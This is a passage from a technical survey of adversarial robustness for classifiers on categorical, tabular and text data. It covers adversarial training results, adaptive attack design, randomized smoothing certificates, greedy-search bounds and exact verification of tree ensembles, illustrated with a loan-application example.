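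Adversarial training can cause the same problem by accident. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* defends two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, by replacing some of the labelled rows in their context with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels, without changing the models' weights. The table shows the percentage of phishing addresses that the models recognised. CAPGD is the gradient stage of CAA, which then adds a genetic search.

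| Model | Defence trained on | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | none | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | CAPGD | 95.6 | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| TabPFNv2 | CAA | 96.2 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| TabICL | none | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL | CAPGD | 96.4 | 95.8 | 31.0 |
| TabICL | CAA | 97.3 | 97.0 | 75.6 |

The defence trained on CAPGD made TabPFNv2 almost perfectly robust to CAPGD, but the model did hardly better against CAA than it did with no defence. CAA's genetic search found valid adversarial examples for about 69% of the phishing addresses after CAPGD had found almost none. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that attacks combining several methods can get past defences tailored to only one.

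Training on CAA produced a much larger improvement, but the test again used the same attack as the training. Extending CAA's genetic search from 50 to 200 generations cut both undefended models' accuracy on phishing addresses by more than half, so a search longer than the default 100 might also lower the 69.4% and 75.6%. The maximum distance was again 0.5, so the results provide little evidence about changes of category.

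Accuracy measured on only one class can fail to reveal the harm a defence does. In the same tests, the defence trained on CAA lowered TabICL's accuracy over all patients in the intensive care data from 83.6% to 81.5%, because the model raised more false alarms. The share of positive cases that the model recognised rose from 75.5% to 76.2%.

### What an adaptive attack would look like

An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is needed to test whether the defence removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find. The tester works out which changes the defence did not cover in training, or which information it withholds from an attacker, then designs a search that tries those changes or works without that information.

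HotFlip training uses one gradient computation to choose many changes. An adaptive attack can recompute the gradient after each change, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did, or run the classifier on the altered texts to measure their actual loss. In Xu and colleagues' tests on IMDB, the LSTM trained with HotFlip had an error of 50.63% under the genetic attack and 75.24% under SA. Without the defence, the errors under the two attacks differed by only 2.2 points. The defence hindered the genetic attack far more than SA, although SA may also have had more replacements to choose from.

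PAdvT trains the model on the changes that PCAA finds, but PCAA can miss combinations. In the loan example, it may select "education" and miss the combined effect of "business" and "lodger". The model then learns to resist "education" but stays vulnerable to the pair. An adaptive attack could start PCAA from many different sets of probabilities, including some far from the original record, and use a larger ζ than in training. It could also try changes that flipped the prediction of a similar model without the defence. On short records with few categories, trying every pair of changes would be better still.

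ASCC trains on mixtures of synonyms, so an adaptive attack should search for real words that the mixtures represented poorly. It could start from several complete replacements of the text, changing each word to the synonym furthest from the original in the trained embedding space. It could then swap one or two words at a time and keep every text that changes the model's answer. Because ASCC brings synonyms closer together, gradients may be unreliable, so the attack should compute the exact loss of each candidate.

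The obvious weakness to look for in IGSG is sensitivity to combinations of features that have little effect separately. The penalty makes single features less influential, which could leave an attack such as GGA with no useful ranking. An adaptive attack would ignore the gradients and try pairs of changes directly, starting with features that often occur together in the other class. If it found many more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks, the penalty would have hidden part of the weakness from them.

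Some defences make adaptive attacks ineffective. Dong and colleagues also tested a model that treats all words connected by a chain of synonyms as the same word. Replacing one synonym with another doesn't change the network's input, so the model's accuracy was 71.3% with or without an attack, and no synonym attack can lower it. The drawback is that words with quite different meanings can end up in one group. ASCC was more accurate, at 82.5% without an attack and 79.0% under the genetic attack, but a better attack could lower the second figure.

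### Whether a sensitivity measure can replace attacks

An attack-free measure has an advantage on data such as IPS, where a search can cover only a tiny part of the allowed changes. It takes the same small amount of computation for every record, and it doesn't make a model look robust just because a search ran out of time. A developer could use it to compare dozens of versions of a model during training.

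But a record can have a low value without being robust, and even a high value comes without an altered record that anyone can check. The value also depends on the reference input. In the simplified loan classifier, "lodger" and "business" each had an integrated gradient of 0.25 when the reference was an application with both. *Robusta* uses the average input as its reference. If 10% of applicants are lodgers and 10% want business loans, the two values drop to 0.0025 each. The measured sensitivity would then be almost zero, although making both changes still raises the confidence from 0.2 to 0.7.

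*Robusta* proves that making integrated gradients more stable is equivalent to adversarial training. The theorem assumes that the attacker is limited by the size of the largest change at any position, so it does not cover an attacker who is limited to changing three events out of 20.

Experiments on images support a weaker connection between robust explanations and robust predictions. In *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), a penalty based on integrated gradients raised accuracy under three kinds of attack in all but one comparison. The penalty was meant to protect explanations of the model's predictions, and the paper treats the extra robustness as a side effect. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) tests the two properties with separate attacks, one that changes the label and one that changes the explanation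 but keeps the label. A model could do well on the second test and badly on the first.

A sensitivity score can also improve because the model has become less useful. A classifier that gives every applicant the same answer has zero sensitivity. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), the training method with the lowest sensitivity reached it by sacrificing accuracy, which is one reason the paper calls for additional metrics. Another method, SAM, looked much better in tests with random changes than in tests with deliberately chosen ones, so an average over random changes can miss the few an attacker would choose.

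Once a developer trains a model to minimise a measure, a good score on that measure is no longer independent evidence of robustness. Zhou and colleagues measure the benefit of their own penalty by adversarial accuracy, which requires running attacks. IGSG is most useful for choosing which models to attack first. To justify using it more widely, a tester could rank a set of models by IGSG and by their accuracy under several adaptive attacks, and see how often the two rankings disagree. The set should include models trained without the IGSG penalty, because models trained with it may have low IGSG scores for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

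## Proving that no small change works

To show that no attack can succeed on an input, a tester has to rule out every allowed change within the budget, by trying them all or by giving an argument that covers them all at once.

### Trying every change

On a dataset the size of Splice, testing every possible change is practical for small budgets. A Splice record has 28,560 altered versions with one or two changes. The record is robust at a budget of two if the classifier labels the original and all of these versions correctly. Any altered version it gets wrong is an adversarial example. The share of test records that pass is the true robust accuracy on the test set, so there is no need to estimate upper or lower bounds.

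The table shows how long it takes to try every altered version of one record at 10,000 evaluations a second.

| Changes allowed | Splice | PEDec | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| up to 2 | 3 seconds | 21 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| up to 3 | 3.7 minutes | 24 days | 4.8 years |
| up to 4 | 3.5 hours | 82 years | 22,600 years |

Running an attack first saves much of this work, because a record that the attack flips needs no further check. Suppose the test set is a fifth of Splice, or 638 records. Checking all of them at a budget of three would take 39 hours. The best attack in Xu and colleagues' tests flipped 86.6% of records at that budget, which would leave about 85 records and five hours of work. The remaining records would take about nine days at a budget of four and about 300 days at five. A hundred machines could cut the 300 days to three, but no realistic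 number of machines would be enough to check IPS with four changes.

### Random swaps and a vote

Randomised smoothing can prove robustness without trying every change. It turns any classifier into a new one that makes many randomly altered copies of a record, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. An attacker who changes a few features can shift the mix of copies only by a limited amount, so the answer will stay the same if its majority is large enough.

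*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives how large the majority has to be when the budget limits the number of changed features. In each copy, every feature keeps its category with probability α and switches to each of the other d − 1 categories with probability β = (1 − α)/(d − 1).

For the loan application, let α be 0.7, so that β is 0.1. Suppose 95% of the copies receive the answer "will repay", and an attacker then changes the purpose from "car" to "business". The mix of copies changes as follows:

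| Purpose in the copy | Copies of the original | Copies of the altered application |
|---|---|---|
| car | 70% | 10% |
| education or repairs | 20% | 20% |
| business | 10% | 70% |

Changing the loan's purpose to "business" makes copies with that purpose seven times as common. In the worst case, all of the 5% of copies classified as "will default" have that purpose, so their share grows to 35%. "Will repay" still wins with at least 65% of the vote. The same calculation applies to any other single change, so the smoothed classifier's answer is certified for a budget of one change.

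Two changes can do more damage. Copies that contain both new categories make up 1% of the original record's copies and 49% of the altered record's. Copies with one new category and one unrelated swap rise from 4% to 28%. If the 5% of wrong votes all come from these two groups, wrong votes rise to 77% and "will default" wins. To be certified against two changes, the original prediction would need more than 98.86% of the original record's vote.

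The general method sorts all possible copies by how much more likely they are to come from the original record than from the altered one. It assigns the correct votes to the copies at the top of this list until they add up to the observed share p. The probability of those copies under the altered record, ρᵣ(p), is the smallest share that the correct class can have after r changes. The smoothed answer is certified if

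ρᵣ(p) > 1/2

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that such a bound depends on the classifier only through p, so smoothing works with any classifier. The bound is also quick to compute because, according to *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), the copies fall into only 2r + 1 groups, however many features or categories there are. The same paper's method allows different swap rates for zeros and other values. This helps with records such as those in EHR, where most of the 826,000 indicators are 0 and switching even 1% of them would add thousands of false diagnoses.

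### The smoothed model is a different classifier

A smoothed classifier can be certified on an application where the original classifier is vulnerable. Suppose the original loan classifier predicts "will default" exactly when housing is "lodger" and purpose is "business". Only 1% of the random copies of the employed tenant's application have both values, so "will repay" gets 99% of the vote. That exceeds the 98.86% needed to certify the smoothed answer for two changes, even though changing those two features changes the original classifier's answer.

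The proof is still correct, because the smoothed classifier gives a different answer from the original. For the altered application, 49% of copies keep both "lodger" and "business", so "will repay" wins by 51% to 49%. But the smoothed classifier is robust because it ignores a combination that the original could recognise, so it also predicts "will repay" for a real lodger who wants a business loan and would default.

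A tester can compute the vote exactly for a three-field application, which has only 64 possible copies, but has to estimate it for longer records. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 copies per input and took a lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence. If the model classifies 99% of the 100,000 copies as "will repay", the lower limit is 98.90%, just high enough to prove that no two changes work. With the same share of 10,000 copies, the limit is 98.65%, which is high enough for only one change.

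This number of evaluations does not depend on the budget. On Splice, trying every change takes fewer than 100,000 evaluations at a budget of two and about 22 times as many at three. At budgets below three, trying every change takes fewer evaluations, and the result applies to the original classifier.

Features with many categories make smoothing much harder. An IPS event has 1,102 alternatives, so random copies of the original record almost never contain the particular event an attacker inserts. The vote gives almost no information about copies that do contain it, so the bound has to treat them all as misclassified. Unless the vote is nearly unanimous, more than half of the altered record's copies must contain none of the inserted events, so for r changes (1 − α)^r must exceed 1/2. For five changes, α has to be below about 0.13. Only two or three of the 20 events in a typical copy would then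 be genuine, and a classifier could hardly tell how urgent the threat was.

For text, a synonym list limits which words can be swapped. *SAFER* (2020) replaces words with random synonyms and estimates the vote from 5,000 altered copies of the text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found that SAFER gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%, because its random swaps connect many words with unrelated meanings. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and chooses synonyms with a dictionary and word embeddings, so finding them takes no extra model queries.

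### Whether greedy search can certify an input

*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) argued that greedy search can solve the certification problem for any classifier that meets a mild smoothness condition. If a failed greedy attack proved that no small change works, smoothing and enumeration would often be unnecessary. Orsini and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, give a theorem of this kind for the greedy attack FSGS.

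Let G be the correct class's lead in confidence after FSGS has failed, and G* its lead after the best possible attack within the budget. The theorem states that

G ≤ e^(−γ) + (1 − e^(−γ)) · G*

where γ is the submodularity ratio, which is low when changes work much better together than separately. Rearranging gives

G* ≥ (G − e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

The input is therefore robust if G is greater than e^(−γ). Orsini and colleagues write the two leads as absolute values, which would make a successful attack look like a lead for the correct class. The conclusion holds only if G* is negative when a wrong class is ahead.

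The proof requires a large lead. After the greedy attack, the correct class must still be ahead by more than 0.37 with γ = 1, and by more than 0.61 with γ = 0.5. In the loan example, greedy search leaves "will repay" ahead by 0.55 to 0.45. This lead of 0.10 is too small to prove robustness at either value, and an adversarial example does exist. For SGS, a faster variant that considers only a random selection of features in each round, the required lead at γ = 1 is 0.75.

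A tester also needs a proven lower limit for γ. Orsini and colleagues derive one from the size of the gradient and limits on the classifier's curvature. If the gradient has size 1, the curvature lies between 0 and 10 and the budget is five, their most favourable formula gives a limit of only 0.038. The required lead is then 0.96, so the classifier would have to remain almost completely certain of the correct answer after the attack. If two changes work only in combination, γ can be zero, and the required lead is then more than 1, which is impossible.

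The theorem guarantees that FSGS gets within a certain distance of the best attack if γ is known and the search finishes. The theorem can prove that a single input is robust only if the remaining lead is greater than e^(−γ). Orsini and colleagues report no value of γ for their detectors, and they stop the search after 60 seconds on intrusion data. Their experiments measure how often attacks succeed, but don't prove that the inputs on which the attacks failed are robust.

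### Exact answers for stumps and trees

An exact answer can take much less computation when the classifier has a simple structure. Suppose the loan classifier added up separate contributions from each feature, and the largest increases in its confidence in "will default" were 0.15 from "education", 0.10 from "self-employed" and 0.02 from "lodger". Together they would raise the confidence from 0.20 to 0.47, still below 0.50. Nine evaluations, one for each single change, would then prove that none of the 63 altered applications flips the answer. The proof fails for the classifier in the example because "lodger" and "business" have a joint effect.

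Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, apply this idea to stumps, decision trees that each use only one feature. For each categorical feature, they find the replacement that does the most harm, then add up the r largest effects. This greedy selection is optimal because no feature's effect depends on another feature. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two classes, for models that use only the categorical features of two tabular datasets.

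| Changes allowed | Adult (8 categorical features) | Credit (7 categorical features) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 48.2 |
| 2 | 33.5 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

For these models, certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy, because any record without a certificate has an adversarial example made from those r replacements. With two changes allowed, both models score below 50%, the score a model would get at every budget by giving every record the same answer.

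Ordinary trees let features interact, which makes the problem harder. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single tree can be verified in time proportional to its size, but that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles. One exact method describes the trees as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the nearest adversarial example, where "nearest" can mean the fewest changed features (*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, 2021). For one-hot data, the tester would add the rule that each feature has exactly one active position and count a swap as one change.

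Researchers disagree about how practical exact verification is. Horváth and colleagues call it intractable for tree ensembles in most settings. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes it as generally possible for decision trees, though computationally demanding, and contrasts them with modern neural networks. The size of the ensemble probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues have a faster method that gives close lower bounds for ensembles of hundreds of deep trees, and *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes earlier work that reached 800 trees. A lender that uses a modestly sized tree ensemble may therefore be able to get proofs that it couldn't get for a neural network trained on the same table.

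### Between the certificate and the attack

When true robust accuracy takes too much computation to find exactly, a certificate and an attack can together bound it. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a correct and certified answer, gives a lower bound, and adversarial accuracy gives an upper bound.

In the earlier test on 1,000 loan applications, the classifier still got 540 right after the attack. Suppose a certificate covers 310 of those. True robust accuracy is then between 31% and 54%, and the other 230 applications are undecided. If the tester tries every allowed change on these 230 and finds adversarial examples for 90, true robust accuracy is exactly 45%.

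Both ends of the interval must refer to the same classifier, allowed changes and inputs. With smoothing, the attack has to target the smoothed classifier, because accuracy under an attack on the original one could fall below the certified accuracy. *S-GBT* (2026), a certified defence against word substitutions, measures accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. If that accuracy were 80% and clean accuracy were 90%, the upper end of the interval for all texts would be 72%, the product of the two.

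Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very close. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the best model on IMDB reviews had 75.0% accuracy under a genetic attack and 74.2% certified accuracy. The certificate came from interval bound propagation, which works through the network one layer at a time, computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's value under any permitted substitution. An answer is certified if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score. Computing these bounds takes only two passes through the network, according to *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

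The narrow interval depended on training the model with these bounds. For models trained on randomly altered reviews instead, the same method could certify almost nothing, partly because intervals don't capture how units vary together. If two units always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the intervals allow any difference from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that the bounds are too loose to use on the language model BERT.

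Smoothing leaves a wide gap for another reason. Its bound has to hold for every classifier with the same vote, including one whose errors all fall on exactly the copies that the attacker makes more common. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits with black-or-white pixels, where they could also try every change:

| Pixels changed | Certified accuracy | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
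| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| up to 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

With two changes, about 15% of the images were robust but had no certificate, a gap that even a perfect attack could not have closed. Lee and colleagues ran a test on molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, using the structure of a smoothed decision tree to compute its worst-case vote exactly. The general bound differed from the exact value by an average of 36 percentage points for one change and 40 for two. Much of the gap between an attack and a certificate can therefore come from the proof method, so a low certified accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier is vulnerable.

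### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the changes allowed in its proof. If an intruder inserts one event at the start of a 20-event log, every later event moves by one position and the last one drops out. All 20 features may change, so a certificate for five substitutions would not cover this single insertion. *AdaptDel* (2025) addresses such cases by deleting random parts of a sequence instead of replacing them. Its certificates hold up to a given edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions.

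Certifying a model separately against changes to categories and changes to numbers does not certify it against both at once. A category change may remove most of the majority in the smoothed vote, and a small change in income may then be enough to reverse the result. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a joint bound in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* and tested it on a linear classifier for the Adult data. With no category changes, certified accuracy was still above 30% when the numbers could move by a distance of 1.9, but with two category changes the method certified nothing beyond a distance of 0.75.

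A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original to save computation has no guarantee. Even for the smoothed version, the proof usually relies on a sample of copies. At 99.9% confidence per record, about one in 1,000 records could be wrongly certified. Enumeration and the exact methods for trees avoid this sampling error.

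Finally, each certificate applies to only one input. Certified accuracy of 31% on 1,000 test applications suggests a similar rate for new applications from the same population, give or take three percentage points, but it doesn't show which of them are safe. A lender can compute a certificate for each new application without knowing the correct answer. The certificate proves that a few changes would not alter the prediction, but the prediction may be wrong. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. For example, an attacker can look for an application that the classifier already gets wrong, and a certificate for it would only prove that a few changes would not correct the mistake.
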